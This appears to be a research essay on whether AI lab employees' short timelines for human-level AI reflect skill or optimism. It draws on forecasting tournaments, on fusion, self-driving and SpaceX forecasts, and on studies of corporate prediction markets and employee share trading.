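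The climate questions make the experts' advantage on AI look less like good judgement. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and these climate technologies, which made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate about the climate technologies. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, so the AI experts may still have had good reasons for their forecasts. But if experts tend to be optimistic about their own field however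 it progresses, leaning the right way on four AI questions is weak evidence of skill.

A simple rule that extended the current trend did better than the typical individual in either group. The questions favored this rule because many concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Still, scaling believers have long done something similar by extending the curves for computing power and performance. Their main skill may have been a willingness to trust a trend when others kept finding reasons it would stop.

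### Does a short timeline go with accurate forecasts?

If short timelines came from good judgement, people who have them should also be better at forecasting other things about AI. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasting competition provides a rough test. The 421 entrants had short timelines, but they did not consistently overestimate progress. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a test of fixing real software problems (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%) and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). They also underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half, forecasting an annual rate of $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

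Entrants in the competition who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who gave a later date. People with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There were too few real skeptics to compare with believers. The results do suggest that someone can forecast the next year of AI well without expecting machines to reach that level by 2030, and that among people who already follow AI, timelines are a poor guide to forecasting accuracy.

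Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in that competition, checked ten of her January predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had thought five were about 80% likely to come true by December and the other five about 20% likely. Several people she respects had told her the predictions were too bullish. By mid-August, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. It was furthest ahead in mathematics, where AI systems had solved every problem at the 2026 Olympiad. But no agent had organized a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra points out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

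### One bet with many results

The experts in the 2022 tournament gave each of the four AI outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four depended largely on whether language models would keep improving as companies made them bigger and trained them better. If they were effectively a single event, the ratio would be only about 3.

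A lab researcher who predicted in 2022 that models would get much better at coding, exams and mathematics was right three times, but all three predictions came from one belief about scaling. The staff's record would be more convincing if it included questions on which scaling believers disagreed, such as whether reinforcement learning alone would be enough, because some of them would have had to be wrong.

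### The labs that bet on something else

People have also founded AI companies on ideas other than scaling. Cycorp grew out of a project, begun in 1984, to write down common sense by hand as millions of logical statements, and it never became large. Vicarious, founded in 2010, hoped to reach general intelligence by imitating the brain's visual system, and became part of an Alphabet robotics company. OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019, then closed its robotics team two years later. The people who worked on these projects presumably had reasons for thinking AGI might be near, but hardly anyone surveys them today.

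Suppose ten equally able groups had each bet on a different route to advanced AI, and one route worked. The group that chose it would attract the money, grow to thousands of employees and have an excellent record, even though its judgement was no better than the others'. A survey of "frontier labs" in 2026 would include only that group, because only a group whose bet succeeded would have become a frontier lab. This survivorship effect is weaker for individuals who joined after the winner was clear, but the right choice was also easier for them to see.

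Choosing the forecasters before the results are known avoids this problem. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all prominent by 2022, before anyone knew how models would perform in 2025 and 2026. Their later forecasting successes are therefore stronger evidence than their founders' early faith in neural networks. But the labs' dated public forecasts from this period come mostly from a few leaders, who often expected advances sooner than they came.

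### From test scores to dates

Someone can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what a high score means rather than how soon models will get one, so rapid progress on benchmarks can't settle which of them is right.

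The 2022 tournament found no relation between people's short-run accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. Predicting danger is not quite the same as predicting a date for AGI, but the result is a reason not to treat success on near-term questions as a qualification for distant ones. A closer test will be the question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, which experts in 2022 thought 9% likely and superforecasters 1%.

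Economic forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Altman expected agents to change companies' output sooner than they did, while enthusiasts in Epoch's competition greatly underestimated what customers would pay for AI. High revenue doesn't mean the whole economy has changed. Amodei's best-known economic warning, made in May 2025, was that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, and most of that period is still ahead.

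### How much credit have the believers earned?

A rough calculation suggests how much an outsider should raise their trust in the scaling believers' judgement. It treats the improvement in AI since 2022 as one event with a probability of about 25%, the average that the tournament's experts gave across the four questions. If the believers were just optimists who would have predicted the improvement anyway, their prediction carried no information and had a 25% chance of coming true. If they were good judges, suppose the chance was 70%. What happened is then about 2.8 times as likely if they were good judges, so an outsider who initially saw a one-in-three chance that they were should now put it at about 59%. The increase should be larger for an outsider who thought the improvement less likely. Someone who shared the superforecasters' average of just under 10% should go from one in three to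 about 78%.

The scaling believers earned this credit by expecting models to keep getting much better at tasks with checkable answers, and little of it extends to the labs' dates. By Redwood's estimate, reaching Amodei's 90% would take two to three times as long as he implied, and nobody knows whether a five-year forecast would slip by the same factor. In the earlier example, staff arrived at a lab expecting human-level AI in 8 years, while other qualified people expected it in 20. An outsider who starts at 20 years and moves halfway to 8 on a logarithmic scale would expect it in about 12.6 years, before considering anything staff have learned inside the lab. Halfway seems generous for the date itself, because entrants with short timelines forecast 2025 no better than those with longer ones. Moving a third of the way gives 14.7 years.

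## What do fusion, space and self-driving show about fields that attract optimists?

The scaling believers' record covers only a few years, and their most important forecasts can't be checked yet. Fusion power, self-driving cars and space travel also attract optimists, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check. Insiders in all three fields set dates and missed them, often by years. In self-driving and space, they also built things that well-informed outsiders had thought impractical.

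### Insiders in surveys of experts

The Austrian economist Gunther Tichy looked for insider optimism across many technologies in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2004. He used Delphi surveys from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, in which a panel of experts answered the same questions in several rounds and saw the group's earlier answers before replying again. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of a subject more highly were more optimistic about it. Among the top experts, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government, especially about whether an innovation would be realized at all.

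Tichy says top experts are optimistic because they are personally involved in the technology and because they underestimate how hard it is to get an invention built and adopted. The second reason fits his finding that optimism was greatest for the least pioneering innovations and for organizational ones, where the obstacles are presumably practical rather than scientific. But he wrote only four years after the Austrian survey, before most of its forecasts could be checked. The top experts were optimistic compared with people who knew less, and some of them may have been right. Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with less specialized people from different kinds of employer.

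Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini's *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* found a less clear pattern in estimates of energy costs. It combined 16 studies in which 169 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. Each expert gave a most likely cost, a low cost that the actual cost had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high cost that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The paper measured uncertainty as the high cost minus the low cost, divided by the most likely cost.

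By that measure, academics were slightly more uncertain than experts in private companies, by about 12%. If a company expert's estimate was 10 cents per kilowatt-hour with a range from 7 to 13, a comparable academic's range would run from about 6.6 to 13.4. Experts who answered in person were 33% more uncertain than those who answered online or by mail, a larger gap than the one between academics and company experts. A good interviewer may push people to consider extreme outcomes, but people who agree to a long interview may also already be more open-minded.

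Company experts were not consistently more optimistic about costs than academics. Academics gave lower best-case costs for nuclear power and carbon capture, higher ones for biofuels, and similar ones for solar power. Nemet and colleagues suggest that each group relies on its own experience. Companies had installed so much solar power that academics and industry could estimate its cost similarly, while nuclear companies in Europe and the US had built little for decades.

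The nuclear result fits poorly with a simple theory of selection. People who work for nuclear companies presumably believe in nuclear power, yet they were less hopeful about its cost than professors were. Perhaps their close knowledge of the work had taught them about the obstacles, as AI Impacts thought expertise might. Optimism can also be correct. In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Verdolini and Diaz Anadon compared older expert forecasts of energy costs with actual costs, and found that the experts had mostly expected too little progress.

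### Fusion companies and public programmes

Fusion produces energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, asks private companies every year when someone will. In the 2026 survey of 56 companies, 71% expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026) adds that well over half of the companies expect fusion to be both on the grid and commercially viable within 15 years.

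Fusion companies' confidence seems to have fallen in a year when they raised a record amount of money, though six companies had joined the survey and three had withdrawn. The 71% is down from 84% in 2025, a figure reported in World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) presents the 71% as a rise in confidence since the first survey in 2021, but The Engineer reported that year that the same share of companies, 71%, thought a grid connection in the 2030s was achievable.

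In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 31 of 41 companies (76%) expected to deliver power to the grid themselves by 2035, but only 24 of 45 (53%) expected anyone to have done so by then. The second share should be at least as large as the first, because a company that expects its own plant to be running by 2035 should also expect the world's first plant to be running by then. Not every company answered both questions, so it is barely possible that none of them contradicted itself. More likely, some respondents were more skeptical about the industry than about their own machine. Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model predicts something similar, since everyone in it thinks that others overestimate their own chances.

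Public programmes and independent physicists mostly give later dates.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 56 private companies, 2026 | First plant delivers commercial electricity | By the 2030s, according to 71% |
| US National Academies, 2021 | Pilot plant, given coordinated investment | 2035–2040 |
| UK government programme | STEP prototype plant operates | 2040 or soon after |
| European programme | DEMO demonstration plant operates | 2050s |
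| John Holdren, 2026 | Successful commercial reactor | Not before 2050 |
| Daniel Jassby, 2022 | Electricity from fusion | Probably not within fifty years |

The American date comes from the American Nuclear Society's *A new goal for fusion* and overlaps with the companies' dates. Holdren, who was President Obama's science adviser and wrote his doctoral thesis on plasma physics, made his bet in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026). He acknowledges he has not followed fusion closely since 2017, but his earlier caution has held up well. In 1989, a committee he chaired thought large-scale commercial use could begin in 2015 at the earliest, and more probably in 2030 or later.

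Ordinary selection could produce a gap of this size. Counting from 2025, the median company expected the first plant in about 10 years, while the European programme's date was at least 25 years away. Suppose that fusion scientists as a whole typically expect a plant in 25 years, that their estimates vary as much as those of the qualified people in the earlier model, and that a tenth of them join companies. A correlation of about 0.52 between expecting an earlier date and joining a company would then account for the whole difference.

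Venture funding is a good reason to expect such a correlation. Funds usually aim to return investors' money in about ten years, so a founder who expects fusion in 2060 will struggle to raise money from them, but a physicist with the same view can still work in a public laboratory. Ian Hutchinson, who led a national fusion experiment at MIT, spent nearly thirty years answering questions about when fusion would arrive with "not on the grid in my lifetime". The field attracts people who care about fusion, and the companies attract those among them who also expect it soon. University AI departments and frontier labs may differ in the same way.

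Private evidence probably explains less of the gap in fusion than it might in AI. Companies know more than outsiders about their own machines, but public laboratories have produced the best results, and any physicist can work out what those results imply. Holdren does this for the Joint European Torus (JET), a large experiment in England that produced an average of 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds in late 2023. A power plant could have turned that into about 7 megawatts of electricity, while JET was using about 500.

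Skeptics have been right about the best-known fusion company deadlines that have passed. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several. Tri Alpha, now called TAE, promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. Helion expected that by 2017 it would get as much energy from fusion as it put in. In 2014 Lockheed expected a small prototype power plant in five years. Manheimer, who thinks all the private companies will fail, chose these examples because they were wrong. His list leaves out Commonwealth Fusion Systems, whose target has lasted better. When the company started in 2018, its chief executive expected to put fusion power on the grid in 15 years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *The Guardian view on fusion* (2018), thought this might be too optimistic. In 2025 the company was still aiming for the early 2030s.

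Scientists' forecasts have followed a similar pattern. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 texts from the previous four decades and fitted a curve to the waiting times they mentioned. On that curve, the first fusion power was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023, which gives expected dates of 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date slipped by almost three decades between 1993 and 2013, then did not change over the next ten years. The data are rough, because the study counted jokes about fusion always being 30 years away as forecasts, and some of its most recent texts repeat the companies' dates. Public projects have also slipped. In 2024 the managers of ITER, the international experiment under construction in France, postponed its first runs with full fusion fuel from the mid-2030s to 2039.

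### Two critics from inside fusion

Lawrence Lidsky had worked on fusion for about twenty years when he published *The Trouble With Fusion* in MIT's *Technology Review* in 1983. He helped run the university's Plasma Fusion Center and had founded the *Journal of Fusion Energy*. He thought researchers might well succeed scientifically, but wrote that "even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." Researchers had chosen to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and that reaction releases fast neutrons, which damage a reactor and make it radioactive. Lidsky argued that any such reactor would therefore be large, complex, expensive and unreliable.

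Lidsky said he went public because "I couldn't get an internal discussion going". MIT News' *Retired MIT Professor Lidsky dies; questioned fusion power research* records that he resigned from the center soon afterwards and that Congress cut fusion funding by 5% the next year. His case is an example of selective attrition. It also suggests that agreement among insiders can depend partly on who is willing to raise doubts at work.

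The fullest reply came sixteen years later, when Stacey's *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999) answered Lidsky point by point. Lidsky had thought a reactor's plasma would need a radius of at least two to three metres, and Stacey argued that better control of the plasma had reduced this to about one metre. He also argued that new alloys would resist neutrons better than steel, and that engineers had made other complex machines, such as jet airliners, reliable. But he agreed that neutron damage still needed a lot of research, and he projected that in the mid-21st century, electricity from fusion would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission reactors. That comes close to conceding Lidsky's main point, that fusion had to be much better than existing power sources to be worth having.

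Stacey also described a gap like the one between AI labs and the public. Most people working on magnetic fusion saw substantial achievement and good prospects, while decision-makers outside the programme were closer to the critics. The argument is unsettled because nobody has built the reactor. After Lidsky's death, Jeffrey Freidberg, then head of Lidsky's old department, said Lidsky's messages had stood the test of time. But five fusion companies now have some kind of agreement with a customer, including Helion with Microsoft and Commonwealth with Google. These agreements suggest some demand for a reactor, though a customer risks little by promising to buy electricity from a plant that may never run.

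Daniel Jassby worked for 25 years at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and published his best-known critique of fusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2017. Much like Lidsky, he argued that about 80% of the energy from deuterium and tritium comes out as fast neutrons, so a reactor would share many drawbacks of the fission plants it is meant to improve on (WISE International, *Fusion scientist debunks fusion power*). Advisor Perspectives' *The False Hope Behind Nuclear Fusion* (2023) quotes him as saying that he had begun to look at fusion "more dispassionately in my retirement". If that is accurate, working in the field had colored his judgement for years, much as Yoshua Bengio says working in AI colored his.

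Jassby later wrote that fusion electricity was probably unachievable within half a century. In a letter that Inference (2022) published with Jassby's answer, Hutchinson agreed that this would be right if ITER were the only option, but thought a recent result might have made the forecast too pessimistic. For a plasma to mostly heat itself, the magnetic field strength multiplied by the radius of the ring that holds the plasma must exceed roughly 20 tesla-metres. JET reaches about 10, and ITER should reach 30 because of its size. A team from MIT and Commonwealth had just demonstrated much stronger magnets, which would let its planned SPARC machine reach 22 with about one twenty-fifth of ITER's volume.

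Jassby answered with a different extrapolation. Fusion researchers measure performance by Q, the fusion power a plasma produces divided by the power used to heat it. A plasma that mostly heats itself has a Q of about 5. Jassby got a Q between 0.6 and 2 for SPARC when he scaled up from MIT's previous high-field machine, and about 3 when he scaled up from JET. Both men used published figures, so their disagreement came from how they extrapolated, not from private evidence. Running SPARC should settle it, but the machine's start has slipped from 2025 to 2027.

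Hutchinson updated much as an insider should. He had a long timeline for decades, in a job that did not require a short one, and he shortened it somewhat when a specific experiment worked. He also thought SPARC's schedule was optimistic. But MIT was a partner in the project, so he was not a detached observer.

### Self-driving cars

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, told a TED audience that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure his son wouldn't need one. That December Elon Musk said Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford promised to put a car with no steering wheel into ride-hailing service by 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides by then. General Motors announced in 2017 that it would launch a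 self-driving service in dense cities in 2019. Tesla, Ford, Lyft and General Motors all missed their dates.

Google's self-driving project, renamed Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, in six American metropolitan areas, and planned to add more cities that year. When Waymo ordered its fleet of Jaguars in 2018, it expected to have enough of them within a few years to give a million rides a day. In China, Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by autumn 2025. Robotaxis are now an ordinary way to get around parts of San Francisco or Wuhan, but nearly everyone in the world still rides with a human driver.

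The insiders of 2015 to 2018 did have evidence, some of it public. California requires companies to report how often a test driver has to take over from the car. For Google's cars, the rate fell from about 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. People who saw their system improve fourfold in a year had reason to think they were nearly finished. But 0.2 per thousand miles is still once every 5,000 miles, and American drivers go roughly half a million miles between police-recorded crashes. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. Nobody could tell from the figures how long the rare and strange situations would take to solve. Similarly, METR's finding that AI is improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks doesn't show how long the other tasks will take.

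Self-selection probably explains some of the optimism. Several leaders of these projects, including Urmson, had raced driverless vehicles in US government competitions in the 2000s, when few others took the idea seriously. But self-selection can't explain Ford's forecast very well, because Ford's executives had not joined a carmaker because they believed in self-driving. They had watched Google and Tesla and did not want to be left behind. In 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the industry had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive.

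No well-known survey from those years separates company engineers from other experts, so one can compare only individuals. Insiders disagreed among themselves. In 2016 Urmson told another audience that self-driving would reach people in three to thirty years, depending on where they lived. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere in all conditions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, an informed outsider, predicted at the start of 2018 that even a restricted driverless taxi service in a major American city would not arrive before the early 2020s. All three forecasts have proved more accurate than the promises of 2016.

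Anthony Levandowski, a founding engineer of Google's self-driving project, became one of the self-driving industry's harshest critics. In October 2022 he told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that hardly any industry had spent so much on research and delivered so little, and that its combined revenue was probably close to zero. By then he had fallen out badly with Google and was running a company that automated trucks on industrial sites. He was right about the previous decade, but his timing was poor because Waymo was about to grow very quickly. His case shows that insiders who turn skeptical can be as wrong about the next three years as those who stay.

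The skeptics were much closer to the truth about when robotaxis would arrive, but Google's engineers were right that robotaxis could work. Most of Google's rivals were wrong about their own companies' prospects, even where they were right about the technology. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

### SpaceX, Mars and reusable rockets

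Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 because he wanted people to settle Mars, and the company has hired with that goal in mind. Musk interviewed the early employees himself. According to Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk, applicants who passed the technical tests had to write him an essay on why they wanted to work there. The essay probably screened out engineers who thought settling Mars was a silly idea, but someone who thought it was fifty years away could still write a good one. Anthropic's "Why Anthropic?" question is a milder version of the same filter.

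SpaceX's dates for Mars have been consistently wrong. In 2017 Musk planned to land two cargo ships there in 2022 and to send people in 2024. In December 2020 he was highly confident that people would land around 2026. No SpaceX craft has reached the surface of Mars. In February 2026 Musk said the company had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, because one on Mars would take more than 20 years.

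The same workforce was right about reusable rockets. For decades, companies had thrown away most of a rocket after one flight. In 2013 Richard Bowles, an executive at the European launch company Arianespace, told a conference that reusability was a dream. SpaceX landed a booster after an orbital launch in December 2015, flew a used one in March 2017, and has since flown some boosters more than 30 times each.

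Outsiders who accepted that a booster could land still doubted that reusing it would save money. Tory Bruno, then the head of SpaceX's rival United Launch Alliance, argued in 2020 that a fleet would need to average about ten flights per booster to break even. Musk replied that two flights were enough for SpaceX, because recovering and refurbishing a booster cost less than a tenth as much as building one. Only SpaceX had the repair bills, so in this case insiders had private evidence that mattered. Bruno and Bowles were well-informed outsiders, but their rockets were not reusable, and they had as much reason to doubt the idea as SpaceX had to promote it.

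SpaceX was right about reuse but was not good at setting dates. In 2011 it announced that its larger Falcon Heavy rocket would fly in 2013. The rocket first flew in February 2018, so it took two and a half to four times as long as planned, depending on when in 2013 the company had meant to launch.

Optimism may also have helped SpaceX's rockets to work. The first three launches failed, and a staff chosen for realism might have given up. Someone forecasting a technology they are building is partly stating a plan, and believing in the plan can make it more likely to succeed. But optimism was not enough for Kistler Aerospace, which also had experienced engineers and a plan for a reusable rocket in the 1990s and went bankrupt before flying one.

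### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fusion, space and self-driving differ from AI in ways that make it unsafe to apply Falcon Heavy's delay to the labs' forecasts. If lab staff say 5 years and their forecast slips by the same factor, human-level AI would take 12 to 20 years. The top of that range is what outsiders in the earlier examples already expected.

AI researchers can check their forecasts much sooner than people in fusion or space can. Labs release new models every few months, and a researcher who expected too much of the last one usually finds out within a year. A fusion physicist may wait a decade or more for the next large machine, and a good launch window to Mars opens only once every 26 months. Frequent feedback ought to make people better forecasters, but it doesn't always. Musk could check his self-driving forecasts every year, yet for most of a decade he kept predicting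 full autonomy within a year or so. The feedback AI researchers get is also mostly about test scores and coding, not about dates for human-level AI.

Software takes less time to build than physical technology. Fusion companies need new alloys and a supply of tritium, and a robotaxi company has to persuade regulators city by city that its cars are safe. An AI lab can release a new model to millions of people on the day it is finished. This makes long delays less likely for AI that works on a computer, but not for AI that has to run a hospital ward or repair a roof, where rare mistakes can be as serious as they are on the road.

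AI may also speed up its own development, which a fusion reactor can't do. METR concluded that this was probably happening at Anthropic. If the acceleration continues, delays in AI could be shorter than in any of these fields, and a forecast that allowed for the usual delays could give too late a date.

The goals also differ in clarity. Everyone will know when a fusion plant is supplying a city or a person is standing on Mars. No comparable event would mark the arrival of human-level AI, so a lab could declare success early, or critics could keep raising the standard, and a missed forecast would be harder to recognize.

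Finally, fusion and Mars come to mind as comparisons partly because they are famous for being late. Experts mostly underestimated progress in solar power, as forecasters did with AI's progress in mathematics, so a list of comparisons that began with solar would look quite different.

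## Are employees' forecasts about their own companies informed or merely optimistic?

Forecasts about fusion or Mars can take decades to check, but some companies have asked their staff to forecast outcomes that would be known within months. The results show how well people can predict how a company will do when they chose to work there and may own shares in it.

### Betting on deadlines at Google

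Google, Ford and Koch Industries have all run internal prediction markets, where employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays 1 when a product launches by the end of June, and it trades at 0.46, the traders collectively put the chance of a launch by then at about 46%. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analyzed the trades at all three. Bo Cowgill had helped start Google's markets while working there.

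Google's markets were the busiest. Between April 2005 and September 2007, 1,465 people made 70,706 trades on 270 questions, such as how many users Gmail would have at the end of the quarter. They traded in an artificial currency, which Google converted each quarter into raffle tickets for $10,000 in prizes. Ford asked staff from relevant departments to forecast weekly sales and to predict whether focus groups would like possible new features. At Koch, which makes basic materials, 57 hand-picked employees bet mostly on outside events such as commodity prices and elections.

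Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the traders forecast more accurately than experts at each company, as measured by mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome). The traders' error was 26% lower than that of Ford's official sales forecaster, though this difference could be due to chance because the comparison covers only 78 forecasts. Their error was 27% lower than that of the Google product managers who helped to set up questions about demand, and 8% to 9% lower than that of the experts at Koch. The experts also worked for these companies, so the study shows that many employees forecast better than one, but it doesn't test whether employees forecast better than outsiders.

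Google's traders were also too optimistic about their company. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) examined questions with two possible answers, one of them better for Google. Counting every trade equally, the better answer for Google was priced at 46% on average but came true 20% of the time. Across all the questions that mattered to Google, traders overpriced the best outcome by about 10 percentage points.

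The bias depended heavily on the subject, as Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates show.

| Subject of the question | Markets | Price of the best outcome for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Whether projects would finish on time | 38 | 24 points too high |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points too high (could be chance) |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points too high (could be chance) |
| News from outside the company | 42 | 11 points too low |

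Google's employees were too optimistic about their own work but not about outside news, which suggests that Google had not simply hired cheerful people. This pattern fits Van den Steen's theory that people overestimate their control over what they have chosen to do. Koch's traders, who bet on events they could not control, showed almost no bias. The table shows that the accuracy and the optimism came mostly from different questions, because the comparison with product managers covered only demand.

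At Ford, traders overpriced possible new features by about 11 points on average. When employees were divided about a feature, focus groups never liked it enough to reach Ford's threshold. But the data cover only 15 days. Betting on a feature also always meant buying, so traders who simply preferred buying to selling would look optimistic. In the version published in 2015, Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention an optimism bias only at Google.

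What AI will be able to do by 2030 depends partly on whether lab staff and their competitors finish what they are planning. A survey question asking staff to predict this is therefore more like a question about a Google deadline than one about commodity prices, so the Google results are a reason to expect staff to give dates that are too early.

Some of Google's optimism may have been deliberate. The company showed the market prices on its internal home page, so people on a late project had a reason to bet that it would finish on time. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and were more likely to back good outcomes. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. They knew the work, but most had no particular project to defend. METR's evaluators were in a somewhat similar position at Anthropic, though they had spent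 much less time there.

Employees sometimes bet against their own company's projects. When Google spent six quarters trying to hire a senior executive for a new project, traders bet heavily that it would fail. One of Google's leaders joked at a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four cases at other companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after traders forecast trouble with a project, including one project that became a famous debacle.

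Optimism at Google rose and fell with the company's share price, which deliberate talking-up can't easily explain. After a fairly ordinary 2% daily rise in the shares, traders priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. The effect was gone a day later. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to mood, because real news about the company should have had a lasting effect. Anthropic polled its staff in August 2026, before its shares were on the market. A poll taken now, just after a sharp rise in the shares, might find shorter timelines simply because of that rise.

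### New hires were more optimistic

Google's newer employees bet modestly more optimistically than those who had been there longer. On a scale from −1 (the worst outcome) to +1 (the best), traders who had joined a year later took positions about 0.07 more optimistic on average. Most of Google's recruits in those years came straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these recruits had not yet learned that deadlines at Google were goals rather than forecasts. Google officially advised teams to set goals they would meet 65% of the time.

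One explanation for the greater optimism of Google's newer employees is that people arrive too optimistic and experience corrects them. This fits the idea that companies attract optimists, but it counts against the idea that enthusiastic colleagues make people steadily more optimistic. However, the study compared people hired at different times and didn't follow anyone from their first day. The most optimistic employees may have left after a few disappointments, or Google, which had become rich and famous, may have attracted more optimistic people each year.

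If new hires at AI labs resemble Google's, their inexperience matters a good deal at Anthropic, where most of the staff are very new. Anthropic's longest-serving employees should then give later dates than its newest ones. If private evidence kept shortening people's timelines, the longest-serving employees should instead give earlier dates. But Anthropic also hires many experienced people, who have presumably seen deadlines slip elsewhere.

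Google's traders improved with practice. They overpriced the best outcomes by about 21 points at the start of the period and not at all by the end. Traders who had done well tended to bet against this bias and keep trading, while unsuccessful traders tended to stop, so attrition improved the forecasts by removing people who had been wrong. Attrition can't improve a lab's timelines in this way, because nobody can show that a colleague's date for human-level AI was wrong until that date has passed.

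The markets also provide rare evidence about how colleagues influence each other's forecasts after joining a company. Cowgill and colleagues used desk locations at four of Google's American sites and found that people who sat close together made similar bets. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, a person was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. The bets of people on different floors of a building were no more alike than those of people in different cities.

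Google's American staff moved desks about every 90 days, which made it possible to check whether neighbours came to agree or were seated together because they already did. People's bets resembled those of colleagues they had sat beside three months earlier, but not those of colleagues they would sit beside three months later, so the agreement evidently followed from sitting together. The data can't show whether neighbours were sharing facts or just confidence.

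### What employees do with their own company's shares

Employees also reveal their expectations when they buy or sell their employer's shares. The share price should already reflect what investors know, so if employees' trades predict later price changes, the most likely reason is that they have private evidence.

*Information distribution within firms* (Huddart and Lang, 2003) studied more than 50,000 employees at seven companies who held stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. Employees who exercise their options early, buying the shares and then selling them, give up the chance of a bigger gain later, so a wave of early exercises suggests that staff are worried. After adjusting for other things that affect when people exercise, the study found that the shares returned 10% more over the next six months when few employees were exercising than when many were.

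Junior employees' decisions predicted the price at least as well as senior employees' did. That is odd if the information came from confidential plans, since senior employees know more about those. Perhaps junior employees noticed falling orders or late projects before their managers reported them, but the study did not establish what they knew, and seven companies is a small sample.

The slides *Do non-executive employees have information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2010) describe 411 companies between 2002 and 2007 whose employees could buy shares, usually at a 15% discount. In the published article, *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2016), the quarter of companies whose employees bought most outperformed the quarter whose employees bought least by 10% in the following year. Companies with heavy employee buying also went on to have faster sales growth and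 were less likely to end a run of rising earnings. The link between buying and share returns was stronger where outsiders knew less about the company, as one would expect if employees were acting on private evidence.

Some workforces bought a lot of shares every year, and lasting differences between companies accounted for about 80% of the variation in how many employees took part. But according to the slides, participation clearly predicted returns only at companies where it varied a lot from year to year. An investor therefore seems to learn more from a recent rise in participation than from participation that is always high.

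*Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns* uses the CVs of people at public companies to show that the rates at which ordinary staff join and leave a company predict abnormal returns on its shares. This suggests that people who choose an employer often know something about its prospects, which gives some support to selection on judgement.

*What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2018) studied explicit forecasts from Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously review their companies and say how they expect the business to do over the next six months. The average forecast helped predict a company's operating performance, and predicted it better when it came from a larger and more varied group. It predicted bad news more strongly than good news. *Are Online Employee Posts Solid Performance Indicators?*, a summary from FIU Business, the business school at Huang's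 university, reports that long-serving employees' forecasts were more informative than newcomers', which fits the results from Google.

If employees are usually positive about their company, a gloomy forecast from them is more surprising, so outsiders should pay particular attention when AI lab staff lengthen their timelines after seeing new results, as Jerry Tworek did.

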